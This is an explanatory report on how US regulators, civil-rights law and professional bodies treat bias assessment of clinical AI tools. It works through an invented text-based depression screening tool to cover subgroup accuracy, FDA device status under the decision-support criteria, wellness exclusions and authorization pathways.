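# Bias assessment of clinical AI tools in the United States: what regulators and professional bodies expect, and how it applies to text-based screening

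## What bias assessment means and who can require it

Bias assessment of a clinical AI tool means measuring whether the tool performs as well for some groups of patients as for others, and deciding what to do about any differences. The groups are usually defined by race, ethnicity, sex, age, disability or language. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the federal office that certifies health-record software both set expectations for developers. So do civil-rights law, state law and the standards of the health professions.

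As of early December 2026, no federal rule sets a general numerical limit on how far a tool's accuracy may differ between groups. FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups "similarly", but FDA attaches no percentage to that word. The agency can set figures for a particular type of device, so some products may face their own limit. Developers of other products must propose an acceptable difference and defend it.

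FDA's list of authorized AI-enabled devices begins in 1995 and had grown to about 1,450 entries by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most of these devices analyze images or physiological signals. In July 2025, radiology accounted for 77% of the list, and all specialties outside the five largest, including psychiatry, together made up 6% (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, *FDA Oversight*, Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Developers of software that analyzes what people write about their mood will find few earlier products to use as models.

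### The example tool

An invented text-based screening tool, software that reads written language and flags people who may have a condition, will serve as an example. A company sells it to primary care clinics, where it reads the answers adults type into an intake form, the messages they send to the clinic and the notes clinicians write after visits. It computes a score between 0 and 1 for each patient. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the developer, the tool adds a flag to the patient's record suggesting follow-up for depression. A nurse or physician then decides whether to call the patient, offer a questionnaire or do nothing.

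The tool may legally be a medical device even though it makes no diagnosis. That depends on the company's stated purpose for it and on four statutory criteria that exclude some decision-support software from FDA oversight.

### Measuring accuracy, overall and by group

To score the tool, the developer needs a reference standard, an independent judgment of who has the condition. Here that could be a diagnostic interview by a clinician who has not seen the tool's output. Suppose clinicians interview 1,000 adults and find that 100 have depression. The counts below are invented.

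| Patients | Depressed, flagged | Depressed, missed | Not depressed, flagged | Not depressed, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language English (800) | 68 | 12 | 72 | 648 |
| Other first language (200) | 10 | 10 | 18 | 162 |
| All (1,000) | 78 | 22 | 90 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, which is 78 of 100, or 78%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, which is 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is 78 of 168, or 46%. More than half the flags are false alarms, which is common when screening for a condition that most people do not have.

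Calibration is a property of the score, so it can't be measured from a table that records only who was flagged. If the score is well calibrated, roughly 30 in 100 patients who score about 0.3 will be depressed. If the true figure is 30 in 100 for native English speakers but 50 in 100 for everyone else, the score understates the second group's risk, and a single threshold will tend to miss more cases in that group.

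An overall sensitivity of 78% might satisfy a buyer, but in this example it is 85% (68 of 80) for native English speakers and 50% (10 of 20) for other patients. The gap does not appear in specificity, which is 90% in both groups. It is also small in accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, which is 89.5% for native speakers and 86% for the others. Accuracy is a poor measure in any case, since a program that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate on these patients.

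The overall figure looks healthy because it is an average weighted by where the cases are:

overall sensitivity = (80/100 × 85%) + (20/100 × 50%) = 78%

Smaller groups have less effect on overall sensitivity. If patients with another first language supplied only 5 of the 100 cases and the tool missed all five, overall sensitivity would still be about 81%, which is higher than in the table. This is the reason to measure subgroup performance, meaning accuracy calculated separately for each group. Subgroup performance is hard to estimate from few cases, though. With only ten hits out of twenty, the true figure could be well above or below 50%.

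Equal results on every measure are often out of reach. Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of the group that has the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If a depression screening tool has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups, 49% of its flags are correct in a group where 10% of patients have depression, and 68% are correct in a group where 20% do. Whenever prevalence differs, a tool that raises any false alarms cannot have equal sensitivity, specificity and share of correct flags across groups, so somebody has to decide which difference matters most for the intended use. For a first screen, that is usually the difference in sensitivity, since a patient whom the tool misses may get no follow-up. This conflict is also one reason a general numerical limit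 on group differences would be hard to write, because a rule-maker would first have to choose the measure.

FDA has not settled on one measure. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, lists those the agency mentions in its draft: sensitivity, specificity, both predictive values (the negative one is the share of unflagged people who don't have the condition), the underlying counts and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under the curve is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Because it describes only ranking, two groups can have the same area under the curve but very different sensitivity at the threshold the clinic uses.

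### Three meanings of "bias"

People who discuss bias in clinical AI often mean different things by it, and the remedies differ accordingly.

In the statistical sense, bias is a systematic difference in a tool's errors or effects between groups, such as the gap between 85% and 50%. An assessment measures this difference, and "bias" has this meaning below unless a rule defines it otherwise.

Engineers also call a dataset biased when it does not resemble the patients on whom clinics will use the tool. If the developer trained the example tool on notes from suburban clinics where nearly everyone spoke English from childhood, the data are unrepresentative. This gives reason to expect unequal errors but does not prove them, and they can also occur with a representative dataset. If clinicians tended to overlook depression in older men, for example, their notes would record fewer signs of it and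 many of the men's diagnoses would be missing. Adding more records of the same kind would reproduce the omission. If the developer used those diagnoses as the reference standard, the tool would look accurate for older men because it repeated the clinicians' mistakes.

Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion about what a person or institution did. It depends on whether a statute covers that person or institution, whether it protects the characteristic in question, and what kind of proof the law accepts. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars recipients of federal money from discriminating by race, color or national origin. Discrimination can be intentional, or it can take the form of disparate impact, where a policy that applies to everyone harms one group more than others. A clinic that ran the example tool on all its patients, and so missed more depression among immigrants,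 would be a clear example of disparate impact. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a final rule under Title VI that drops disparate impact as a way of determining discrimination. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers this change. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the main nondiscrimination law written for health care, has to be considered separately.

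A large gap in sensitivity is therefore not automatically illegal, and a lawful tool may still work badly for some patients. Closing the gap may even create a new legal problem. For example, if a developer lowered the threshold only for patients whose first language is not English, the tool would treat patients differently because of their group.

### How much force each kind of document has

Much of what developers read about bias is not binding on them, so each document's legal force matters as much as its content.

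Statutes come first. The Congressional Research Service notes that FDA has authority only over software that meets the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company that sells such a device without required authorization breaks the law and risks seizure of the product, an injunction or penalties. Regulations, which agencies write under powers from Congress, are legally binding in the same way. Device regulations include rules on quality management and reporting harmful events.

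Special controls are binding conditions that FDA attaches to one type of moderate-risk device. The agency often writes them when it authorizes the first product of a new type through the De Novo pathway, which Sandalow and colleagues describe as the route for novel devices of low to moderate risk. Later makers of the same type of device must meet them too. Special controls can therefore turn a general recommendation into a requirement for one type of product. For example, if FDA required results by race, sex and age as a special control for depression-screening software, a maker who left them out could not lawfully sell under that classification.

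Guidance is weaker because it only states an agency's current thinking. FDA explains that "should" in a guidance document means something is recommended, not required. A developer may take another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations, so ignoring final guidance is not in itself a violation. But FDA must still find reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and according to Sandalow and colleagues, its reviewers examine, among other things, whether the device performs consistently across patient groups. A company that submits no subgroup results, and gives no good reason for leaving them out, can expect questions and delay, and may not get authorization.

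Draft guidance has even less standing, since the agency may change it after public comment. FDA issued its draft on AI-enabled devices on January 7, 2025, and marked every page as not for implementation. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on October 2, 2026, that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, so it was still a draft then. Developers would be unwise to disregard it, because it is the fullest public indication of what reviewers may ask for.

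A discussion paper comes at an even earlier stage. In August 2026 FDA released one on devices that use generative AI, which composes new text or images, and took comments until October 19. The law firm Katten describes it as "a framework for dialogue, not draft guidance or policy". Ignoring it has no consequence except a lost chance to influence the eventual rules.

Ideas can move between these levels. FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, which lets a developer make updates that the agency has authorized in advance, in a 2019 discussion framework. Congress wrote it into statute in 2022, and FDA published final guidance on it for AI-enabled devices in August 2025. A requirement can also go unenforced without any change in the law. For some low-risk products, FDA announces "enforcement discretion", meaning the product is legally a device but the agency does not expect its maker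 to seek review.

Professional standards are separate from this federal system. A medical or psychological association can discipline its own members under its ethics code, and a court may consider its standards as evidence of what counts as careful practice. Those standards bind a software company only if a contract, statute or regulator adopts them.

### Who binds whom

Each authority's requirements apply to a different party. The last column applies the distinction to the example tool, which has a sensitivity of 85% in one group and 50% in the other.

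| Authority | Whom it binds | Means | What the gap could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | The maker of a medical device | Statute, regulations, special controls | Questions in review, a narrower intended use or refusal of authorization |
| Federal health IT office (ONC) | The vendor of certified health-record software | Conditions of certification | Disclosure to users, until December 28, 2026; no cap on the gap |
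| Civil-rights law | A hospital or clinic that takes federal money | Title VI, Section 1557 | A complaint or investigation into how the clinic used the tool |
| Professional bodies | Their members | Ethics codes, practice standards | A complaint against the clinician or psychologist |

The second row is about to change. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification program for health-record software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, describes the program as voluntary, but few vendors can stay out because hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. When HHS issued an earlier rule on algorithm transparency, certified products supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to the department's announcement in Health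 IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

Since January 2025, a vendor whose certified software offers a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes, and manage the tool's risks. The HTI-5 rule ends both duties (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*) and takes effect on December 28, 2026 (Government Accountability Office, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Until then, both duties remain in the regulations. They apply to the record vendor, so a company that sold the example tool directly to clinics would not have them.

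Many decision-support tools also fall outside FDA's device review. The commentary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for those tools. That seems broadly right, apart from general consumer-protection law, but the rule applies to the clinic. A developer that sells a non-device tool and takes no federal money will seldom have a direct federal duty to test it for unequal errors. The requirement is more likely to come through a purchase contract, from a clinic that is responsible for how it uses the tool and wants results by group before it signs.

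## Deciding whether a text-based tool is a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its maker's purpose. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is a product intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing a disease or other condition. Software that meets this definition is a device unless Congress has excluded it. A tool with a disclaimer that it "does not diagnose" can still be a device, because FDA has long regulated software that supports a clinician's diagnosis. The agency takes a broad view in mental health. Its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists products that increase a patient's access to mental health professionals among those intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition. A company that sells the example tool to find possible depression is therefore selling a device,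 unless an exclusion applies.

The most relevant exclusion comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the device law. Clinical decision support is not a device if it meets all four criteria in that section. FDA explains how it interprets these binding criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding final guidance dated January 29. That document makes a minor correction to a January 6 version, which had replaced guidance from 2022. FDA still listed the guidance as final in September 2026.

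FDA applies the test to each function of a product separately. If the example tool both listed options for a clinician and sounded an alarm about suicide, the list could be non-device software while the alarm remained a device. The exclusion does not cover software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of device. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also bring a function back under regulation, after notice and comment, if the Secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

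### The four criteria

| Criterion | To stay outside device regulation, the software must | Main change from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a bodily sample, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body | FDA adds that readings taken at separate visits generally do not form a pattern |
| 2. Medical information | Display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as practice guidelines | The information no longer has to be the kind that clinicians normally discuss |
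| 3. Recommendations | Support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | FDA will not enforce device rules against a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate |
| 4. Independent review | Enable the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it | FDA now discusses time pressure and automation here |

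An ordinary text-based tool should meet the input criterion. FDA describes a signal acquisition system as one that measures something about the body for a medical purpose, and a pattern as repeated measurements of a signal. Although a year of messages from a patient is a sequence, the messages are not bodily measurements. A tool that also timed the patient's keystrokes would be harder to classify.

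The medical-information criterion covers symptoms, demographics, some test results and discharge summaries, so a patient's statement that she has stopped sleeping easily qualifies. In 2022 FDA confined the category to information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients, and Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that nobody could tell what that included. FDA now accepts less usual information if "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed studies or clinical guidelines, support its relevance to the patient's care. Suppose the example tool's score rises when a patient often uses the word "I" or sends messages at three in the morning. Those habits may predict depression in the training data, but the developer would still need accepted evidence that they are relevant to the patient's care.

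The recommendations criterion requires the user to be a health care professional, which FDA defines as someone licensed, registered or certified to administer care. Nurses, clinical social workers and psychologists count. A flag sent only to an unlicensed receptionist probably would not qualify. The software may inform or influence the professional's decision, but it may not give a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive.

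FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter about what counted as a specific output. Gonzalez and Newberger compare the two texts and show that FDA then treated software as a device if it gave one answer instead of a list. FDA also treated software as a device if it reported that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease or gave a risk score for one, which describes the example tool almost exactly. FDA has since deleted both statements but kept the rule against specific outputs. It now also promises enforcement discretion where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

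Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of FDA's enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats such software as potentially non-device software. Gonzalez and Newberger read the guidance to mean that the software is still a device, but one FDA has chosen not to regulate. FDA's wording supports their reading, since the agency still writes that a specific output "fails Criterion 3". The difference matters to developers because FDA can withdraw its discretion without any change in the statute, and a product that relied on it would then need authorization.

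Whether a tool meets the independent-review criterion depends on what the clinician can see and has time to consider. FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, users, and patients; identify the inputs; and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The output for each patient should also flag missing or unexpected data. The example tool might warn that the patient left the intake form blank or wrote in a language in which the developer had not tested the tool.

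A tool used in emergencies can fail this criterion however good its explanation is, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to study it. In 2022 FDA made time pressure part of the recommendations criterion. The agency has since removed it from that discussion, but its list of device examples still includes tools for urgent situations, and in most cases FDA writes that they fail both criteria. Many readers concluded from the removal that these tools were now exempt, a misreading that Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* corrects.

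FDA has also moved its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. People may follow bad advice, or they may fail to act because they received no prompt. With the example tool, a nurse might accept a false flag or not ask about mood because there was no flag. The tool flags only half of the depressed patients whose first language is not English, so a nurse who relied on it to decide whom to ask would miss a larger share of them than of native speakers.

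### Five versions of the example tool

None of FDA's examples of devices or non-device software involves screening free text for a mental condition. The classifications below are therefore inferences from the closest examples, and some are much more certain than others.

| Version of the tool | Nearest FDA example | Likely status | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned list of options for a clinician | Follow-up options based on a radiologist's report | Not a device, if the basis is open to review | Moderate |
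| Single score or label | Heart-risk prediction; possible heart-rhythm irregularity | Device, perhaps under enforcement discretion | Low |
| Urgent suicide alert | Alarm for stroke or sepsis | Device | High |
| Advice given directly to patients | FDA's general statement on software for patients | Device, though FDA may not enforce the rules for some low-risk functions | High |
| Same tool fed voice recordings | Analysis of coughs and recited sentences | Device | High for sound, low for transcripts |

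One version of the tool lists several possible next steps and shows the clinician the passages it relied on, such as remarks about poor sleep and lost interest. The clinician could offer a depression questionnaire, ask about mood at the next visit, look for a physical cause or wait. FDA's examples of non-device software include one that reminds clinicians about preventive care based on practice guidelines, and one that uses a radiologist's report of low bone density, together with the patient's age and sex, to list follow-up options. Reading a clinician's written findings evidently does not by itself make software a device.

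The harder test is whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. FDA describes software that uses the medical record, including the latest mammography report, to list follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, the use is not urgent, and the clinician has time and training to assess the evidence. FDA still classifies the software as a device because clinicians cannot see exactly which information it considers or which variables most influenced its recommendations. They also lack details about the development and validation data, such as how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity, so they cannot judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

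FDA considers the only depression software among its examples a device for a similar reason. The software ranks authorized treatments for patients who already have a diagnosis, using outcomes from a database of clinical studies, but it does not give clinicians the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A cancer-drug tool of nearly the same design, which does both, is among the non-device examples. A developer can therefore change a product's legal status by changing what information it shows clinicians.

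A developer using a language model may find it difficult to show the basis for a recommendation, because the model can quote a sentence from the record as its reason even if that sentence had little effect on the output. FDA mentions AI only in passing, as one method a developer might summarize, and gives no advice on this problem. The law firm Covington also notes that FDA emphasizes accepted sources without explaining how tools that use proprietary algorithms or novel data can meet that expectation.

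**A single score or label.** This is the tool's original form and the most doubtful of the five. FDA's device examples include software that uses five heartbeat intervals to identify a possible rhythm irregularity and recommend follow-up testing. That software would be a device anyway because it analyzes a pattern, but FDA separately finds that it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive. An output such as "Possible depression, follow up" has much the same form.

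Enforcement discretion might still apply to the example tool. FDA extends it to software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and to software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway. The tool's developer could argue that a follow-up assessment is the only appropriate response to a positive screen.

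That argument has two weaknesses. First, the heart-risk tool relies on established risk factors, while a language model may rely on features of writing whose relevance nobody has established. FDA withholds enforcement discretion from the same heart-risk tool if it adds genomic data without established relevance. Second, in another example FDA accepts a single diagnostic suggestion when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but grief, a thyroid disorder or a bad month at work could explain many of the words that led to the label. Covington points out that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". A cautious developer would plan for device regulation or ask FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, the agency's named contact for such questions. A tool that gave only a number would have an even weaker case, since it would also fail independent review.

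A tool that reads a message, detects signs of immediate suicide risk and notifies a clinician at once is almost certainly a device. FDA classifies software as a device if it analyzes patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and raises an alarm. Suicide is not one of those examples, but an imminent attempt is life-threatening and calls for a fast decision.

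FDA's position on estimates of longer-term risk is less clear. It extends discretion to software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not to software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. It does not say how it would treat a prediction for the next week or month. A clinician warned that a patient is at risk of suicide within 30 days might still feel bound to act the same day, so a longer forecast would not necessarily make the decision less urgent.

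A tool that tells a patient her messages suggest depression fails the recommendations criterion because she is not acting as a health care professional. Explaining the result better would not change this, since FDA writes that software supporting or giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

Under a separate policy, FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements for some patient-facing devices. Examples include software that helps people with diagnosed psychiatric conditions, including depression, maintain coping skills through a "Skill of the Day". *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* extends this approach to software that helps people manage a condition without suggesting specific treatments. Both examples concern a condition the user already knows about, so they give little support for treating software that tells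 an undiagnosed person she may be ill the same way. FDA listed a revision of this policy among its plans for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, so developers should check for a newer version before relying on these examples.

FDA classifies software as a device if it analyzes the sound waves of people coughing or reciting set sentences to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection. Its reasons are that the software analyzes a signal or pattern, does not work from medical information and gives a specific diagnostic output. If the example tool measured pitch, pauses or speed of speech from voice recordings to detect depression, it would be a device for at least the first two reasons, even if it presented its results as a list of options.

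A transcript is harder to classify. FDA treats a written report of a medical image as medical information and the image as a prohibited input. By analogy, a tool that receives only text from a clinic's ordinary dictation program might meet the input criterion. The argument is weaker if the company records patients in order to screen them, because its product then acquires and processes sound, even if the final step uses only words. FDA has given no example of either arrangement.

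Building any of these versions on a generative model does not determine whether it is a medical device. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is little help because the agency did not explain which functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Taylor reported in October that draft guidance on generative AI is among FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

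### Subgroup disclosure outside device regulation

The independent-review criterion for non-device status includes some of FDA's expectations about bias, although developers sometimes assume that non-device software is exempt from them. FDA recommends describing the data behind the algorithm so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their own patients, and it mentions relevant subgroups, disease conditions, collection sites, sex and ethnicity. It also recommends describing the validation results so that clinicians can recognize "sub-populations with untested or highly variable algorithm performance".

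For the example tool, that would mean telling clinics that its sensitivity is 85% for native English speakers and 50% for other patients, and that the second figure is based on 20 people with depression. If the developer had never tested the tool on adults over 75, it should disclose that too. Judging by FDA's treatment of the mammography software, saying that the training data were "diverse" would not be enough.

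These labeling recommendations are not binding, and a developer may enable independent review in another way, but the criterion itself is law. A developer who disclosed nothing about subgroups would need some other convincing explanation of how clinicians could judge the tool's output for their own patients. Without one, the software would be a device, and selling it without any required authorization would be illegal.

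The expectation is still much weaker than premarket review. FDA asks for disclosure but sets no limit on the performance gap between groups, so a tool that missed half the cases in one group could in principle remain outside device regulation if its developer plainly disclosed this. The developer also makes the initial judgment about whether its tool is a device, and FDA does not normally examine the evidence before sale.

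How prominently to disclose a gap is also unsettled. The 2026 guidance recommends avoiding "information overload" and putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available as needed. Gonzalez and Newberger take this and related changes as a sign that FDA expects less detailed labeling than before. A nurse looking at an unflagged patient whose first language is Spanish could use the 50% figure immediately, but she is unlikely to look for it if the developer leaves subgroup results in a technical appendix. FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their explanations work, and the display of subgroup results seems worth testing this way.

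### Journaling and mood apps

If a company instead sells its software to consumers as a journal that helps them notice their moods, a different exclusion may apply. Section 520(o)(1)(B) excludes software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), final guidance issued on January 6, explains this exclusion and adds that the agency does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices.

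The policy covers claims about relaxation, stress management, sleep, self-esteem and mental acuity. It also allows some mention of disease. One product that FDA lists as acceptable tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". The policy does not cover claims to help treat an anxiety disorder. FDA gives no example about depression, but a journal that encouraged regular sleep and exercise could probably make a similar claim if it is generally accepted that those habits help people live well with depression.

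FDA's wellness policy excludes any product whose stated purpose is to diagnose, screen for, monitor or manage a disease. It also excludes products whose advertising, user interface or functions include diagnostic thresholds, or prompts that recommend specific clinical action. A journaling app could tell its user, "You wrote about sleeping badly on five days this week," but it would no longer be a wellness product if it told her, "Your entries suggest moderate depression." Calling the app a wellness journal in its terms of service would not change this, because FDA expects a product's labeling and marketing to stay within its stated use.

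FDA permits an app to tell users that evaluation by a professional may be helpful when an output falls outside a range suitable for general wellness. The app may not name a disease, call the result abnormal, give a clinical threshold, recommend treatment or send continuing alerts to manage a condition. FDA wrote much of this passage with sensors in mind, and it is uncertain how it would apply to a journaling app, because there is no recognized wellness range for the words people use about their lives. Gonzalez and Newberger find the idea of such a range unclear even for bodily measurements. They also expect consumers to be confused when an app sends them to a doctor without telling them why.

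The product must also be low risk. FDA asks whether it is invasive or implanted, and whether it uses a technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. A mood journal poses none of the physical dangers in FDA's examples. FDA does not discuss the harm from false reassurance or from an unanswered entry about suicide, and its questions are poorly suited to identifying it. The wellness policy also does not recommend reporting subgroup performance. A mood journal that performed poorly on some dialects could therefore remain covered by the policy without disclosing the problem, whereas decision support for clinicians would come under the recommendations described above.

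### Too loose, or beyond the statute?

Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, presented the January 2026 documents as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. In *FDA loosens AI oversight*, the physician Lazarus (2026) described the revised decision-support guidance as loosening oversight of certain AI-enabled products. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concluded that more products could reach the market without premarket review. Gonzalez and Newberger objected that FDA had made substantial changes without seeking public comment. They considered some of its earlier oversight too conservative, but questioned whether the agency had now put innovation ahead of patient safety, especially for risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

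Other lawyers think the change is smaller. Covington says it is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley describes much of the document as a reframing of FDA's earlier views. They are right about urgent alerts and patient-facing tools, where FDA's position is almost the same as in 2022. But the change could be large for a text-based tool that gives a clinician a single score. In 2022 such a tool was plainly a device that FDA intended to regulate, and now its maker has at least an arguable case that FDA should not regulate it.

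Earlier critics made the opposite complaint, that FDA's 2022 guidance was too restrictive. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told the regulatory-affairs society RAPS that FDA was adding words to the statute, which excludes software that gives "recommendations" and does not require a list of them. Jeffrey Senger, a former acting chief counsel at FDA, argued in the same RAPS article that all decision support is automated, so a concern about automation bias would count against every such product. Healthcare IT News' *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* reported that the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, clinical societies and patient groups, petitioned FDA to rescind the guidance in February 2023. Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Trade Group Pushes Back on FDA's Clinical*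 said the coalition wanted FDA to accept single recommendations and to stop treating time-critical use as automatically disqualifying. McCarty (2023), in *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*, reported that the law professor Barbara Evans filed a second petition for withdrawal that July.

The 2026 revision gives these critics part of what they wanted. Developers may now offer a single recommendation in some circumstances, but only through enforcement discretion, so FDA has not conceded the legal point. For urgent tools, FDA has changed its reasoning more than its conclusion. Its argument is now stronger because the statute requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and someone with only seconds to act cannot do so. The evidence about automation bias remains thin. Cooley points out that FDA still cites only one paper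 on the subject, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute.

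## Choosing an FDA pathway, and what FDA says about language-model tools

A company usually needs FDA's permission to sell a tool that is a device and is not covered by enforcement discretion. FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, are exempt from review before sale. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes the three pathways through which other devices generally reach the market.

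| Pathway | What FDA asks | Who can use it | Where subgroup evidence enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), named after a section of the device law | Is the device as safe and effective as an older one on the market? | Makers of low- to moderate-risk devices with a suitable older device to compare | Special controls for that type of device, and testing of differences from the older device |
| De Novo | Can regulatory controls make a new type of device reasonably safe and effective? | Makers of low- to moderate-risk devices with nothing comparable on the market | The study that supports the request, and any special controls FDA writes |
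| Premarket approval | Has the maker shown, independently of any other product, that the device is safe and effective? | Makers of high-risk devices | The maker's own clinical evidence |

None of these questions mentions race, sex or language. In its January 2025 draft guidance, FDA recommends that companies report subgroup results whichever pathway they use, but the pathway affects how easily FDA can make that recommendation binding.

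### How a 510(k) carries old evidence forward

In a 510(k), the company names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and argues that its product is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. FDA reviews performance testing "as needed" for that comparison. So if the predicate's maker never measured accuracy by group, the new product's maker can show equivalence without measuring it either, unless a special control or a reviewer requires the results.

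Suppose FDA had already authorized the example tool because it finds 78 of 100 depressed patients. A competitor's tool also finds 78, but only 3 of the 20 who are not native English speakers (15%), compared with 10 of those 20 (50%) for the example tool. It makes up the difference by finding 75 of the 80 native speakers. Comparing overall sensitivity would not reveal this problem, although a careful reviewer would probably ask for results by language.

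UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, shows how little new clinical evidence a 510(k) can require. FDA (2025) cleared it on December 23, 2025, as equivalent to an older insulin-dosing product called d-Nav. FDA classifies both as a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", though neither assesses lung function. UpDoc lets patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, which d-Nav did not. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and its usability, but did no clinical testing.

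FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says the usability participants varied in their experience with technology and skill at managing diabetes. Neither public document reports results by race, language or accent. Accent could matter because a misheard blood-sugar reading might produce the wrong dose.

FDA also authorized a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. The plan allows the company to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin to the app and its instructions without a new 510(k), as long as the rules for calculating doses do not change. Adding a language is a fairly limited change for an app that translates fixed instructions, but it would be riskier for the example tool because it would change the text from which the tool infers depression.

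### Has FDA authorized a generative AI device?

Reports conflict on whether FDA has authorized a device that uses generative AI. On June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced that FDA had cleared what it called the first software as a medical device to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. But in September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A health department spokesperson told the publication that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI.

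The two accounts are compatible if they refer to different parts of the product. FDA describes a "Conversation Service" that communicates with patients and a separate service that calculates doses from the clinician's treatment plan. Its summary does not mention a language model. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes UpDoc in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

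FDA has cleared a product, UpDoc, that contains a language model, according to its maker. The public record does not show that FDA has authorized a language model to make a clinical judgment, or how closely reviewers examined the one in UpDoc. UpDoc is therefore a weak precedent for the example tool, where the model itself would judge whether a patient may be depressed.

### How De Novo can make testing binding

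After FDA authorizes a new type of device through De Novo, competitors may use the first product as a predicate in a 510(k), but they must meet any special controls for that type. How FDA words those controls for the first product can therefore determine what later companies must test and disclose.

The nearest psychiatric precedent for the example tool is the pediatric autism spectrum disorder diagnosis aid, regulated under 21 CFR 882.1491. FDA created this device type in 2021 when it granted Cognoa's De Novo request for the product now called Canvas Dx. *FDA Perspective* (Gupta, 2025), a presentation by an assistant director in FDA's device center, lists two products of this type. Canvas Dx analyzes scored video and answers to questions about behavior, while EarliPoint tracks children's eye movements as they watch videos. Both give clinicians an estimate of whether a child may have autism,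 and both obtained 510(k) clearances in 2025. Although they use quite different technology, both have to meet the same special controls.

| Special control for autism aids | A comparable requirement for the example tool |
|---|---|
| Clinical testing of sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values against a reference method of diagnosis | Compare the tool's flags with independent diagnostic interviews |
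| Software validation, hazard analysis and a technical description of the algorithm | Explain how the model turns text into a score, and analyze the harm from missed cases |
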